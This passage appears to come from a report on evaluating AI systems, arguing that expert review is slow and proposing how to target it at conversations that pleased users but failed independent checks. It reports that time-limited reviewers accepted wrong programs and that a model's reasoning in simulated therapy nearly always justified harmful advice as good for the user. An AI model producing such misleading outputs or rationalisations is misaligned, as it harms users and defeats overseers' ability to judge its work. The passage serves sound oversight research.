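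Expert review can assess things that no metric covers, but it is slow. Wen and colleagues gave people ten minutes to judge each program. At that rate, reviewing 3,000 conversations would take 500 hours. People still accepted wrong programs under that limit, and Wen and colleagues consider expert judgement without a time limit too expensive for large-scale use. Giving experts the model's written reasoning may not help them much, because in the simulated therapy setting that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

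A company can make better use of its experts by giving them fewer cases and more time for each. They could review conversations that delighted users but failed an independent check, along with a random sample of conversations that scored well on every measure. Conversations in the random sample are less likely to contain faults, but without them the company would never find the faults that all its metrics miss.
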